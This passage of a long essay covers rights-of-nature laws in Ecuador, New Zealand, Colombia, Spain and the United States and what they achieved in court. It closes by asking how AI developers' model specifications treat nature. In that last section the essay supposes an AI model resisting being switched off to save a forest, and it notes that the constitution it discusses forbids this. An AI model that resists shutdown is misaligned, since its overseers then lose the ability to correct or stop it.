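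Making a river a legal person, like making a company or a ship one, is not evidence that it has moral standing. Even someone who thinks only humans have moral standing can therefore support rights for rivers. Stone observed that a river's guardian could be seen as representing future generations, along with living people whose losses are too small or indirect to justify a lawsuit. He thought economists might accept this, but he also wanted guardians to claim for harms that markets don't measure, such as the deaths of eagles and inedible crabs.

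### Ecuador's rights for all of nature

Ecuador's constitution (2008) gives rights to "Nature, or Pacha Mama" as a whole. It was the first national constitution to give nature rights, according to FDSD (2015), a British foundation concerned with democracy and sustainability. The Environment & Society Portal reports that nearly 64 percent of voters approved it in a referendum. Four articles set out the scheme:

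- Article 71 protects nature's existence and the maintenance and regeneration of its life cycles, structure, functions and evolutionary processes.
- Article 72 gives nature a right to restoration, separate from any compensation due to people who depend on a damaged ecosystem.
- Article 73 requires the state to restrict activities that could cause extinctions, destroy ecosystems or permanently alter natural cycles.
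- Article 74 gives people a right to benefit from the environment and its natural wealth.

In Ecuador, any person, community, people or nation can call on the authorities to enforce nature's rights. Nature has no official guardian, and people don't have to show that they have lost anything themselves. On paper, nature in Ecuador passes all three of Stone's tests.

Nature doesn't own itself under Ecuador's constitution, however. Land can be privately, communally or publicly owned, and the state owns the oil and minerals underground. Farming, mining and drilling can continue, subject to nature's rights. Article 407 bans extracting non-renewable resources in protected areas, but allows an exception if the president requests it and the National Assembly declares it to be in the national interest.

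This design protects places and species that no law names. If Tiehm's buckwheat grew in Ecuador, anyone could cite Article 73 on its behalf. But a right held by all of nature gives little guidance when parts of nature conflict. Nearly every farm or road also disrupts some life cycle, so judges and officials have to decide which disruptions are serious enough to violate the constitution.

### New Zealand's forest, river and mountain

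Each New Zealand law that gives rights to nature makes one place a legal person. These laws are part of settlements in which the government, acting for the Crown, makes amends for breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi, the Crown's 1840 agreement with Māori chiefs.

The New Zealand Parliament's *Te Urewera Act 2014* ended the Crown's ownership of a large forest in the North Island, the homeland of the Tūhoe people, which had been a national park since 1954. The Act gave the land to a new legal entity, named Te Urewera like the forest itself. According to the explanatory note to the *Te Urewera–Tūhoe Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2013), Te Urewera would "effectively own itself". Ruru (2014), a Māori legal scholar, called the Act "legally revolutionary". A board appointed by Tūhoe and the government speaks for Te Urewera. Each appointed four members for the first three years, and since then Tūhoe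 have appointed six and the government three.

The Act protects Te Urewera for its "intrinsic worth" as well as its cultural and national importance. The public can still enter, and businesses can operate there with the board's permission, but the land remains largely closed to mining. The board must, as far as possible, preserve native wildlife and exterminate introduced plants and animals. A sentientist might well object to killing introduced possums and stoats, which can suffer, to protect a forest that almost certainly can't.

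The second law is the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*. Te Awa Tupua is the Whanganui River from the mountains to the sea, with its tributaries and all its "physical and metaphysical elements". Two people speak for it in an office called Te Pou Tupua. *Whanganui Iwi (River Settlement)*, a government summary by Te Tari Whakatau, describes the office as the river's "human face". The *iwi* (tribes) with interests in the river nominate one of the two people, and the government nominates the other.

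The river owns the parts of its bed that used to belong to the Crown, but not the privately owned parts, the water or the fish. Existing permits continue, as do boating and other public uses. Genesis Energy, which diverts water from the headwaters to generate electricity, keeps its existing rights and has a seat on the group that draws up a strategy for the river. Officials making decisions under the main environmental laws must recognise the river's status and values. But nobody needs the guardians' consent to dam the river, take its water or discharge waste into it, although a council may treat the guardians as an affected party when it considers an application.

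The New Zealand Parliament's *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025* made a third place a legal person. The Act includes an apology for the Crown's confiscation in 1865 of the volcano Taranaki and 1.2 million acres of the surrounding region. The new legal person, Te Kāhui Tupua, consists of the volcano, its neighbouring peaks and the lands around them. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, explained that it can own property and that people can defend it in court. The trustees of the local iwi appoint four of the eight people who speak for it, and the Minister of Conservation appoints the other four. Te Kāhui Tupua owns the land in the national park, but the park keeps its status, so recreation continues under the park's rules. Existing private property rights also continue, and the Act doesn't change anyone's rights to water or wildlife.

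These three Acts give each place the general rights of a legal person, which a company also has. None of them lists rights like those in Ecuador's constitution, such as a right to restoration. A river that is a legal person can own land and go to court, but whether it wins depends largely on other laws.

The two designs also differ in who can speak for a place. In Ecuador, a stranger can defend a forest that its neighbours have neglected or been paid to ignore, but could also bring a case that an Indigenous community there opposes. In New Zealand, iwi and ministers choose guardians for their standing and knowledge. New Zealand's design fits relational views better because it gives a particular people a say over a particular place. But if the guardians are timid or short of money, the place may go undefended.

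### Other ways of giving nature rights

Tamaqua, a small town in Pennsylvania, gave ecosystems rights two years before Ecuador did. Its ordinance and later measures take several legal forms.

| Measure | Kind of law | Who holds the rights | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamaqua ordinance (2006) | Local ordinance against dumping sewage sludge | Natural communities and ecosystems within the town | The town or any resident can sue over damage to them |
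| Bolivia's Law of the Rights of Mother Earth (2010) | National statute | Mother Earth, a living system that includes human communities | Lists seven rights, including rights to water, clean air and restoration, and calls for a special ombudsman |
| Colombia's Atrato ruling (2016) | Constitutional Court judgment | The Atrato River, its basin and its tributaries | Judges created the rights, and ordered the government and local communities to choose guardians |
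| Spain's Mar Menor law (2022) | National statute that began as a citizens' petition | A saltwater lagoon and its basin | Has official guardians, but anyone can also sue in the lagoon's name |
| New Zealand's whale bill (2026) | Proposed statute | Whales | Would make animals legal persons, not a place |

Spain's law combines the two designs, so the lagoon has people responsible for it but doesn't depend on them alone. The whale bill raises a different moral question from the rest because whales can almost certainly suffer, so a sentientist could support legal personhood for the whales' own sake. A sentientist would have to justify the same status for a lagoon by pointing to the people and animals that depend on it.

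### Guessing what a river wants

Critics object that a guardian can't know what a river wants, because a river doesn't want anything. Stone replied that the needs of natural objects are fairly clear. He could tell that his lawn needed water when it turned yellow and lost its springiness. He thought this was easier to judge than whether "the United States" wanted to appeal a court decision, which government lawyers have to judge all the time.

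The lawn is an easy example because grass is alive, and drought is bad for it in the sense biocentrists mean. It is harder to say what is good or bad for a river. Damming it might kill its eels and create a lake full of ducks, and nothing in the water shows whether the river is better off. Stone admitted in a footnote that such judgments become less certain as the entity gets larger. He also saw that it can be unclear which entity is the client, since a stream is part of a river and a river is part of the water cycle.

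Guardians don't need to know a river's wishes if the law specifies what to protect. The Te Awa Tupua Act partly does this by listing four values, one of which treats the river as a single living whole from the mountains to the sea. But it also defines health and well-being to include social, cultural and economic health, so the guardians still have much to decide. For example, introduced trout eat native fish but attract anglers. A guardian who has to choose between the native fish and the anglers is interpreting a human standard, much as a charity's trustees interpret its purposes.

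This discretion is risky because a river can't complain if its guardians serve themselves or the government that appointed them. Stone suggested that courts should be able to replace guardians and that a public official should supervise them.

### Rights without duties

Some people think that only those who can have duties should have rights. This would exclude rivers, which can drown people and destroy crops but can't have a duty not to. One objection is that babies have rights without having duties. Someone could answer that babies will normally grow up to have duties, but some people with severe cognitive disabilities never will, and they also have rights.

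The law can also make a river liable for damage without treating it as at fault. Stone suggested that a river's trust fund might pay for flood damage. He found a precedent of sorts in the laws of Alfred the Great, which gave a tree that had killed a man to the man's relatives. He also saw that it could be hard to decide what was liable, since a Nile flood might be caused by the river, the mountains or the snow. A guardian who had to pay every flooded farmer might soon have no money left to spend on the river.

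All three New Zealand Acts give the place duties and liabilities as well as rights, and its human representatives are responsible for meeting them. Parliament limited this burden for Taranaki by leaving the Crown liable for matters such as contamination, buildings and public access on the park land the mountain owns. This is sensible, but it makes legal personhood less like ordinary ownership.

### Legal rights and Indigenous philosophies

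The political theorist Mihnea Tănăsescu compared Ecuador's constitution with the Te Urewera Act in a 2020 article and argued that the relationship between these laws and Indigenous philosophies is mainly strategic. In his view, Indigenous groups have used legal personhood for their own political purposes, but the idea didn't grow out of their philosophies.

The history largely supports him. American lawyers who had helped draft Tamaqua's ordinance also advised the assembly that wrote Ecuador's constitution. In New Zealand, James Morris and Jacinta Ruru proposed in 2010 that Stone's idea could be applied to rivers. Tūhoe had been asking for the return of their land, but that year Prime Minister John Key ruled out giving them ownership of Te Urewera. Making the forest its own owner let the Crown give up the land without transferring it to Tūhoe.

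A legal right also differs from the exchange of gifts between Pachamama and Andean families, because a legal right is a claim that a state agrees to enforce, and the exchange doesn't depend on any state. Article 71 uses Pachamama's name but leaves out the exchange. By contrast, the 2017 plan from Te Urewera's board, on which Tūhoe have a majority, is about managing people for the benefit of the land rather than managing the land.

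Even so, legal personhood can suit the people who borrow it. Morris and Ruru recommended it because they thought it fitted Māori relationships with rivers better than ordinary ownership did. The Te Awa Tupua Act includes a saying of the Whanganui people, "I am the River and the River is me", and recognises their responsibility for the river's health, whereas Stone's proposal did not require guardians to have such a bond with the place.

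Given Tănăsescu's distinction, a critic who shows that legal personhood is a clumsy way to protect a river hasn't refuted the belief that the river is an ancestor, and a supporter can't cite Ecuador's constitution as proof of what Quechua people believe.

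## What rights-of-nature laws have achieved in courts and government

Anyone in Ecuador can go to court on nature's behalf, and its courts have issued far more rulings on nature's rights than any other country's. The first successful case there concerned a road.

### The Vilcabamba River

In 2008 the provincial government of Loja, in southern Ecuador, began widening a road beside the Vilcabamba River. It had no environmental licence and hadn't studied the likely damage, and its contractors dumped rock and soil on the riverbanks. The next year the river flooded several properties, including one owned by two foreigners, Richard Wheeler and Eleanor Huddle. *Defending nature* (Suárez, 2013) recounts that an early expert report found the roadworks hadn't caused the damage, but inspectors from the environment ministry concluded in 2010 that they had.

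The couple's lawyer warned them they would probably get no money if they sued on the river's behalf. They sued anyway, asking the court to order the province to stop the dumping, restore the river's course and remove the debris. A judge dismissed the case on procedural grounds within days. On 30 March 2011 a provincial appeal court reversed that decision and found that the province had violated the river's rights. The judges held that the couple didn't have to prove damage, because the province had to prove that the roadworks were harmless. They said the province could still build the road if it did so lawfully and with respect for nature's rights.

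The court gave the province five days to start following the ministry's four recommendations and told it to apologise in a local newspaper. The recommendations were to contain spills from fuel tanks, clean up contaminated soil, put up signs and set aside proper sites for rubble. None of them required the province to dig out what it had already dumped in the river, although the couple had asked for that.

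The province published its apology in June 2011, adding that the previous administration was to blame. In November inspectors still found fuel spills and badly handled rubble. The road got its environmental licence in August 2013, more than two years after the ruling. By then Wheeler and Huddle had complained to Ecuador's Constitutional Court, which took six years to rule. The court found in *Sentencia N.º 012-18-SIS-CC* (2018) that the province had complied in full. It cited inspections that found rebuilt riverbanks and newly planted trees, and a 2012 court record in which the couple said they were satisfied with the repairs to their land.

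Huddle gave Suárez a quite different account in 2013, saying that the province had removed none of the thousands of tonnes of earth and rock in the river and that almost all the young trees had died. Both accounts could be largely right, because the order was much narrower than what the couple had wanted. Neither the judgment nor Suárez's study includes measurements of the river's flow or fish, so it is hard to say how much the river benefited.

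### Los Cedros

Los Cedros is a cloud forest in north-western Ecuador, home to more than 200 species at high risk of extinction, including spider monkeys and spectacled bears. It has been a protected forest since 1994, but in 2017 the government granted copper and gold concessions over two-thirds of it to the state mining company, Enami, which worked with a Canadian partner, Cornerstone. The municipality of Cotacachi sued. It lost in the local court but won on appeal in 2019 because the state had failed to consult local people. The appeal judges didn't consider nature's rights.

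Ecuador's Constitutional Court upheld the appeal ruling in *Case No. 1149-19-JP/20* (2021) and set a precedent for other courts. Inside Climate News' *Ecuador's High Court Affirms Constitutional Protections for the Rights of Nature* reports that seven judges voted for the judgment and two abstained.

Kauffman and Martin (2023) explain in *How Ecuador's Courts Are Giving Form and Force to Rights of Nature* that the Court started from the idea that nature has value in itself, so judges must consider its rights separately from its usefulness to people. The Court then applied the precautionary principle. If an activity might do irreversible damage and scientists are unsure of its effects, the state must act before the damage happens. The mining companies argued that exploration alone would have a minor impact. The Court replied that a forest with so many rare species needed a higher standard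 of protection.

The Court found violations of nature's rights and of the rights to water, a healthy environment and consultation. The finding about nature made a practical difference. A government can fix a failure to consult by holding a consultation and then trying again, but the Court banned mining in Los Cedros altogether. In other protected forests, it banned mining only where the mining would threaten a fragile ecosystem's natural cycles or could drive a species to extinction.

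Researchers from two programmes at New York University's law school, the TERRA Clinic and the MOTH Project, visited the forest in 2022 and 2024 to find out whether anyone had obeyed the order. Their report, *The Impact of the Rights of Nature* (2024), scores compliance from 1 (acting against the order) to 5 (full compliance).

| What the Court ordered | Score | What had happened by mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|
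| The mining companies must leave and repair any damage | 5 | They had left, and the forest was growing back over their trails and camps |
| Nobody may carry out harmful activities in the forest | 4 | There was no mining, but there were three small ranches |
| The environment ministry must draw up a management plan with local people | 3 to 4 | The ministry published a plan in 2022 but had carried out none of its actions |
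| The ministry must train officials who issue permits | 3 | It had held a one-day course, once in person and once online |
| The ministry must take all other measures needed to protect the forest | 2 | It had taken none beyond the plan |
| The ministry must change its permit rules within a year | 2 | It had reported no significant changes |

The ban worked, but the government did little of what the Court had ordered. A local committee meant to monitor the ministry never produced a report because its members disagreed about mining. A research station with a team of twelve did most of the watching for hunters and miners.

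The two programmes promote rights of nature, which is a reason to be cautious about their judgments, but Ecuador's ombudsman also found that mining had stopped. Their claim that the forest would otherwise have ended up like mined forests elsewhere is less certain, because the companies were still exploring and most exploration projects never become mines. The regrowth is also weak evidence, since the companies had cleared very little.

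### How often nature wins in Ecuador

Kauffman and Martin analysed 55 Ecuadorian lawsuits that invoked nature's rights. Citizens who brought the early cases mostly lost, while the government always won when it invoked the same rights for its own purposes. In 2011, for example, it invoked them against illegal gold miners in the north, and soldiers destroyed the miners' machinery. In 2013 a court rejected a challenge to Cóndor Mirador, the country's first large open-pit mine. Judges at the time generally assumed that a project with the right permits couldn't violate nature's rights.

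In 2018, a temporary oversight council dismissed all nine members of the Constitutional Court for lacking independence, and a new court took office in 2019. Half of the 55 lawsuits date from the next three years, and nature won a larger share of them than of the earlier ones. The constitution's articles on nature had not changed, so the new judges probably explain much of the difference.

Some of the later rulings went well beyond checking permits:

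- **Piatúa River (2019).** A provincial court ruled against a hydroelectric project that had an approved impact assessment and a licence, because it left the river with less than a tenth of its flow.
- **Aquepi River (2021).** The Constitutional Court found that the water authority had violated the river's rights by approving an irrigation scheme that would take 440 litres a second. It set out how officials should measure the flow a river needs.
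- **Mangroves (2021).** The Court struck down a law that allowed "other productive activities" in mangrove forests, a phrase that could have covered shrimp farms.
- **Estrellita (2022).** The Court ruled that individual wild animals have rights too. The case concerned a woolly monkey that officials had taken from the woman who raised her. She died in a zoo 23 days later, long before the ruling.

*Global Patterns and Trends in Rights of Nature Legal Provisions* (Kauffman, 2024) gives a broader count, using Eco Jurisprudence Monitor data up to August 2023. It records 65 initiatives in Ecuador, of which 48 had succeeded, 16 had failed and one was pending. Of the 65, 58 were court rulings, so at least 41 of the successes must have been in court. Worldwide, 229 of the 297 initiatives with a known outcome had succeeded, or 77 percent.

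These figures may overstate how effective the movement is. They count a non-binding declaration and a mining ban equally, and a success means only that a court or legislature approved the measure or claim. Kauffman leads the project behind the database, and its researchers are linked to networks that promote rights of nature. People outside the movement should therefore check how the project classifies unclear cases, though these links don't make the count wrong.

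### Too much power or too little

Critics disagree about what is wrong with these laws. In *Rights of Nature*, a column in the conservative magazine *National Review*, Smith (2026) predicts endless litigation that will threaten jobs and investment, and complains that technical standards take decisions away from elected lawmakers. Bustos (2026), a law professor, responds to critics who call nature's rights vague, undemocratic or merely symbolic, and proposes clearer guidance from legislatures, courts and experts.

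Inside Climate News' *How the Drug War and Energy Transition Are Changing Ecuadorians' Fight* counts just over 70 rights-of-nature cases in Ecuador since 2008, only a handful a year. But a single case can stop a large project. In the Intag Valley, a court revoked a mine's environmental licence because of serious flaws in the methods behind it, which put rare frogs at risk. The low number of cases is therefore not enough reason to dismiss Smith's worry about investment.

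The complaint about democracy has some merit. Kauffman and Martin say that judges defined these rights because the legislature had failed to. One of those judges, Ramiro Avila, had served as a "prosecutor for the Earth" at a citizens' tribunal in 2014. But Ecuadorians approved the constitution themselves, and they recently had a chance to replace it.

### The 2025 vote and its aftermath

On 16 November 2025, Ecuadorians voted on whether to elect an assembly to write a new constitution. President Daniel Noboa said the existing one stopped him from fighting violent crime. Inside Climate News' *Ecuador's Voters Protect Rights of Nature, Reject Proposal to Rewrite Constitution* reports that nearly 62 percent voted no. Environmental groups had campaigned on the constitution's rights for nature, which the result kept in place.

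The vote was not specifically about rights of nature, though. International IDEA's *Ecuador* (2025) reports that on the same day 60.8 percent also rejected foreign military bases and 53.7 percent rejected a smaller legislature. *The People's Verdict* (Martínez-Moscoso, 2025) points to the president's conflict with the Constitutional Court and to fears about losing basic rights. In 2022 Chileans had rejected, by almost the same margin, a draft constitution that included rights of nature, and they too were judging a whole document.

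Ecuador's government has weakened the institutions meant to carry out the courts' orders. In 2025 it abolished the environment ministry, which was responsible for most of the unfinished work at Los Cedros, and moved its functions to the energy and mining ministry. It also froze the bank accounts of dozens of Indigenous and environmental groups and leaders, accusing some of them of financing terrorism, which they deny. In 2023, 59 percent of voters chose to end oil drilling in part of Yasuní National Park, but the government said it needed until 2029 to close more than 200 wells. Campaigners sued in November 2025 to make it comply with the vote.

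The pressure continued in 2026. Morales (2026), in *Indígenas de Ecuador rechazan ley minera de Noboa*, reports that in February Ecuador's government proposed a mining law that would weaken environmental controls, according to the country's main Indigenous federation. In September a group of international organisations published Front Line Defenders' *Informe de la Misión Internacional de Observación y Solidaridad* (2026), a report on attacks against Ecuadorian civil society. A law that lets anyone sue on behalf of a forest doesn't help much if people are afraid to use it. Paz Cardona (2026), in *Ecuador*, reports that Fausto Arechua, a farmer who opposes a mine at Las Naves, takes long detours to get home, carries a change of clothes and avoids phoning his family during the day because of wiretapping.

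Opposition to rights of nature is sometimes local. The Jambato harlequin toad seemed extinct until 2016, when a child found the last known population near the Andean town of Angamarca. Brookshire writes in *What does it mean to give nature rights?* (2026) that the town was delighted at first. Then a road upgrade began without proper environmental safeguards, and a lawsuit over the toad brought its survival into conflict with a road that people need.

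### New Zealand's guardians at work

New Zealand's laws have led to very few lawsuits in nature's name, so their results have to be judged by what the guardians do. The settlement for the Whanganui River included a fund of NZ$30 million for the river's health and NZ$200,000 a year for 20 years towards the costs of Te Pou Tupua, the office that speaks for the river. The money is useful for tree planting, research and meetings, but it is a small amount for a river system that drains thousands of square kilometres of steep, eroding hill country.

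The Te Awa Tupua Act's influence is easiest to see in planning. Local councils, businesses and Māori groups agreed to work by the Act's four values when redeveloping Whanganui's port. Miriama Cribb and two colleagues studied how people were putting the Act into practice, and stressed this kind of collaboration more than the river's status as a legal person. Better working relationships may well lead to a healthier river, but sediment still clouds the lower Whanganui, and the electricity company Genesis still diverts water from the river's headwaters.

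In the best-known use of the new powers at Te Urewera, Tūhoe's governing body began removing dozens of old public huts from the forest in 2022, and burnt some of them down. Wharenui Tuna, a Tūhoe man, went to court because he and others used the huts. The High Court found the demolition unlawful, partly because there was no annual operating plan, which the Te Urewera Act requires. The case shows that someone can hold a forest's representatives to account, as Stone had wanted, although the challenge came from a person who used the forest.

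Independent ecological evaluations of either place are hard to find. Both laws were also Treaty settlements, so returning authority over land and water to Māori is itself a result, even if the eels have not benefited.

### The Atrato and the Ganges

Colombia's Constitutional Court gave the Atrato River rights in 2016 because illegal gold mining was poisoning it with mercury and destroying its banks. The Court ordered the government to clean up the river, end the illegal mining, restore local people's food supply and study the effects of mercury on their health. It required most of this work to be done within months.

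The order produced institutions quickly. Community organisations along the river chose guardians, the environment ministry became the government's representative, and official watchdogs began to monitor compliance. But the plans came late, and dredges have kept mining the river and its tributaries. Armed groups profit from the gold, and tests have found high levels of mercury in some residents. The guardians now have a forum in which ministers must answer them, but no power to arrest dredge crews.

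In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, a Himalayan state in India, declared the Ganges and its tributary the Yamuna legal persons and named state officials among their guardians. The state government appealed, pointing out that the rivers flow through several other states and asking whether flood victims could now sue its officials for damages. The Supreme Court suspended the ruling in July. Stone had worried about the same liability problem 45 years earlier, and the High Court hadn't solved it.

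### Defeats and bans in the United States

Voters in Toledo, Ohio, approved the Lake Erie Bill of Rights in February 2019. Five years earlier, toxic algae in the lake had left hundreds of thousands of people without safe tap water for three days. Fertiliser and manure from farms were a major cause of the algae. The new law gave the lake a right to "exist, flourish, and naturally evolve" and let any resident sue polluters in its name. A farm business challenged the law the next day.

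In February 2020 a federal judge, Jack Zouhary, struck down Toledo's Lake Erie Bill of Rights. He held that the wording was too vague for farmers to know what it prohibited, and that a city couldn't regulate polluters across a lake that borders several states and Canada. The vagueness might be fixable, since Ecuador's Constitutional Court took an equally broad right and worked out how much water a river needs. But the court could do that because the right was in the national constitution, whereas a city's law has to give way to state and federal law. Kauffman found that, as of 2023, no American court had upheld a rights-of-nature law against a challenge on that ground.

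That helps to explain why American initiatives failed more often than others in his data. Of the 121 American initiatives that had been decided, 46 (38 percent) had failed, compared with 22 of 176 (about 13 percent) elsewhere.

In 2018 the White Earth Band of Ojibwe, in Minnesota, recognised the rights of wild rice, or *manoomin*, which is a staple food and sacred to them. In 2021 they sued state officials in the tribe's own court, with the rice as the lead plaintiff. The officials had let the company building the Line 3 oil pipeline pump up to five billion gallons of groundwater. In March 2022, when oil was already flowing through the pipeline, the tribe's appeal court dismissed the case because the officials weren't members of the tribe and the pumping took place outside the reservation.

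Several states have banned such rights. Ohio barred lawsuits on behalf of nature in 2019, a few months after the vote in Toledo. In 2020, Florida barred local governments from granting rights to nature. Voters in Orange County, Florida, still approved rights for their waterways that November, but a judge later dismissed the first lawsuit to rely on them because of the state ban. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 each passed a single law denying legal personhood to nature, animals and artificial intelligence.

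American cases have occasionally got results without a final ruling. The Sauk-Suiattle Indian Tribe sued Seattle in the tribe's own court on behalf of salmon that the city's dams kept from swimming upstream. They settled in 2023, and the city agreed to provide a way for fish to pass the dams. The tribe also had treaty fishing rights and the dams needed new federal licences, so the city may have settled for reasons other than the salmon's own rights.

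### The Mar Menor and newer measures

In November 2024, a majority of Spain's Constitutional Court upheld the law that makes the Mar Menor lagoon a legal person. The far-right party Vox had argued that legal personhood for a lagoon offended human dignity and that the law was too uncertain. The lagoon's representatives have since begun asking courts to let it join pollution cases as an injured party. It is too early to know whether this will lead to heavier penalties or cleaner water.

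More places are adopting such measures. On 7 August 2026 the Waccamaw, an Indigenous people in South Carolina, passed a resolution recognising nature's rights, according to Intercontinental Cry's *Waccamaw Peoples recognize rights of nature, seek greater say in conservation* (2026). The River Avon now has a charter, and a coalition of states, formed in 2026, is seeking a United Nations declaration. A declaration by the UN General Assembly wouldn't bind governments, but judges in some countries might cite it.

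The Community Environmental Legal Defense Fund (CELDF), the American group that helped write Tamaqua's ordinance, published its first annual report on the movement in June 2026. *CELDF releases 1st 'State of Rights of Nature Report'* (Whole Community News, 2026), an article from CELDF's side, says that more than 60 American local governments and tribal nations and over 35 countries recognise nature's rights "in some way". CELDF is an advocate, and "in some way" is a broad criterion. By Kauffman's stricter count, 24 countries had adopted such a measure by August 2023. CELDF's report also warns that opponents may co-opt the movement or make it ineffective.

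### Whether the rights made the difference

Most of the victories had more than one legal basis. The road at Vilcabamba had no environmental licence, which would have been unlawful in any country that requires one. In 2018 an Ecuadorian court cancelled 52 gold-mining concessions that affected the Cofán people, partly because the government hadn't consulted them. The Aquepi judgment relied on the national water law as well as the river's rights. Agustín Grijalva, who drafted the Los Cedros ruling, discusses how nature's rights relate to the human right to a healthy environment in *Rights of Nature and the right to a healthy environment* (2025).

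Kauffman and Martin think nature's rights still added something. They report that Ecuador's courts had never cancelled mining concessions in fragile ecosystems under ordinary environmental law, and that lawyers they interviewed thought the courts probably couldn't have done so. The Los Cedros case supports their view, because the forest's protected status hadn't kept miners out and the consultation ruling might only have delayed the mining. But much of the effect came from the precautionary principle and from making companies prove they would do no harm, and a legislature could adopt both without giving nature rights.

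These laws can also be challenged for a lack of Indigenous consultation. *Avances de los derechos de la naturaleza* (Bogoya, 2026) explains that challengers asked Colombia's Constitutional Court to review a 2024 law partly because Congress had allegedly failed to consult communities before passing it. A law that gives a river rights may affect the people who live beside the river as much as a mine does, so they have a similar claim to be heard.

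It is harder still to show that the rights improved an ecosystem's health. IFLScience's *Mother Nature Has Legal Rights In Ecuador* describes a study in which Viktoria Kahui and colleagues examined 14 high-profile cases around the world and found large differences in how much each law covers. The study helps in comparing legal designs, but high-profile cases aren't a random sample, and comparing the laws doesn't show what would have happened without them.

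The effect of a ruling is hard to separate from other causes. In 2018 Colombia's Supreme Court gave the Colombian Amazon rights and ordered the government to stop deforestation. Deforestation across the country fell by about a third in 2023, then rose sharply in 2024. Observers attributed much of this to an armed group that first restricted clearing in the areas it controlled and then allowed it again. In Spain, the government has committed hundreds of millions of euros to restoring the Mar Menor. If the lagoon recovers, the spending may have helped more than the lagoon's legal status.

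A better test would compare places that gained rights with similar places that didn't. Researchers could match Los Cedros with other protected Ecuadorian forests that had mining concessions in 2017, then use satellite images to compare how much forest each lost before and after the ruling. One forest would be too few for a firm conclusion, so they would need to repeat the comparison for other rulings. The images would also miss much of what the Court was trying to protect, such as spider monkeys, which can disappear from a forest even when its trees remain.

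## How AI developers' documents and AI models treat nature now

Rights-of-nature laws bind governments, companies and citizens, but they don't specify what AI systems should care about. Leading AI developers in several countries now publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance for writing these documents, so each developer largely decides for itself whether a river or a flower should count.

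For their 2021 paper *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence*, Andrea Owe and Seth Baum reviewed academic research, published statements of principles and a selection of AI projects, and found little consideration of non-humans. The main exception was research on whether AI systems themselves might have moral standing. Owe and Baum argued that non-humans should count for their own sake, but took no position on which ones. An earlier review by Anna Jobin and colleagues had found that only 14 of 84 sets of AI guidelines mentioned sustainability.

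### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Claude's Constitution*, a long new document about Claude's values that it uses in training. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) mostly avoid fixed rules in it, and instead try to describe good values and leave Claude to apply them.

Askell and colleagues include "non-human beings" and "the world" among those that Claude's actions could harm. Their list of values for Claude to weigh against one another includes "Welfare of animals and of all sentient beings". That value has the same scope as sentientism, so it covers the possum in Singer's flooded valley but not the pine. The wording about harm is vaguer, because a plant is arguably a non-human being and "the world" could mean the planet or just human affairs. When they explain why Claude should be helpful, they mention the people it deals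 with and humanity as a whole.

The clearest passage about nature, which concerns humility, describes Claude as a newcomer to a world it will often fail to understand. Claude should therefore respect what it inherits and can't replace, "including in the natural world", and take care not to break such things casually. Tiehm's buckwheat fits this description well, since it is irreplaceable and the passage doesn't limit this respect to things that can feel.

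An ecocentrist could read the passage as a call for the respect that people and machines owe to nature. A sentientist could read it as a precaution, because an AI system that understands little might destroy something that people or animals turn out to need. The wording supports both readings, which may suit a company whose customers disagree about ethics, but it gives Claude little help in deciding how much extra haul road a mine should build to spare a flower. The passage also covers only *casual* destruction, which hardly describes a mine that has spent years getting permits.

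Anthropic also sets a few absolute limits. Claude must never, for example, help build weapons capable of mass casualties or join an attempt to kill or disempower most of humanity. None of these limits covers the extinction of another species, so protecting nature depends on Claude's judgment in each case.

That judgment also has limits. Askell and colleagues rank support for human oversight above ethics in general, even when Claude is confident that it is right. If Claude resisted being switched off so that it could save a forest, it would therefore violate the constitution, however much the forest mattered. In ordinary disagreements, Claude can voice concerns but should usually respect the decisions of the people it works for. If a mining company asked it to plan the short road through the buckwheat, Claude would presumably mention the plants and might suggest a detour. It would refuse only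 if it judged the harm serious enough.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reorganised its equivalent document in October 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, sets out five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of their names include the word "human", and none mentions nature.

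Harm minimization or care could still cover nature. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A plant's death can be a foreseeable consequence, but biocentrists and sentientists disagree about whether a plant is among "those affected" in a morally relevant sense. An earlier version of the Model Spec left the same question open, as one of its aims was to prevent serious harm "to users or others" (OpenAI, 2025).

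OpenAI also gives its models less freedom to act on values that nobody has asked them to pursue. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. It follows that the models aren't supposed to set out on their own to benefit wetlands or other parts of nature either.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions line by line and regrets that OpenAI removed a section called "love humanity" along with what it described as style guidance. A smaller change matters more for nature. OpenAI moved the principle that models should control and communicate side effects from the root level, which users can't override, to the user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Damage to plants is usually a side effect, as at Rhyolite Ridge, where nobody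 wants to kill buckwheat for its own sake. The change may make little practical difference, because users already had a good deal of control over which side effects to accept.

Under the new version, models should point out consequences that a user may have overlooked, but should avoid deciding "what future society should choose". An agent that followed this guidance could tell the mining company that its road threatened a rare plant, and would then leave the decision to the company. Nature therefore counts mainly through people, because it gets protection when a law requires it or a developer or user asks for it. The same model could treat the same plant quite differently when working for a conservation trust than when working for a mining company.

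Mowshowitz thinks the contrast between OpenAI and Anthropic has grown, because OpenAI relies on principles for action and Anthropic on character. The contrast is smaller in the haul road case, where both companies would expect the model to raise concerns and then usually defer. It would be larger if an agent had to act with no one to ask and its instructions didn't mention nature. Anthropic's text then gives the agent a reason to spare irreplaceable things, while OpenAI's leaves more to the agent's judgment of what the user would want.

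### Google, UNESCO and the European Union

Google's AI Principles, which the company rewrote in February 2025, are much shorter. Google promises AI that assists people, drives economic progress and helps with "humanity's biggest challenges", and commits itself to human rights and international law. Those challenges presumably include climate change, so the principles give Google a reason to protect nature for people's sake. They give it no reason to protect a plant that no one needs. The principles guide the company's conduct and don't specify in detail what values its Gemini models should have.

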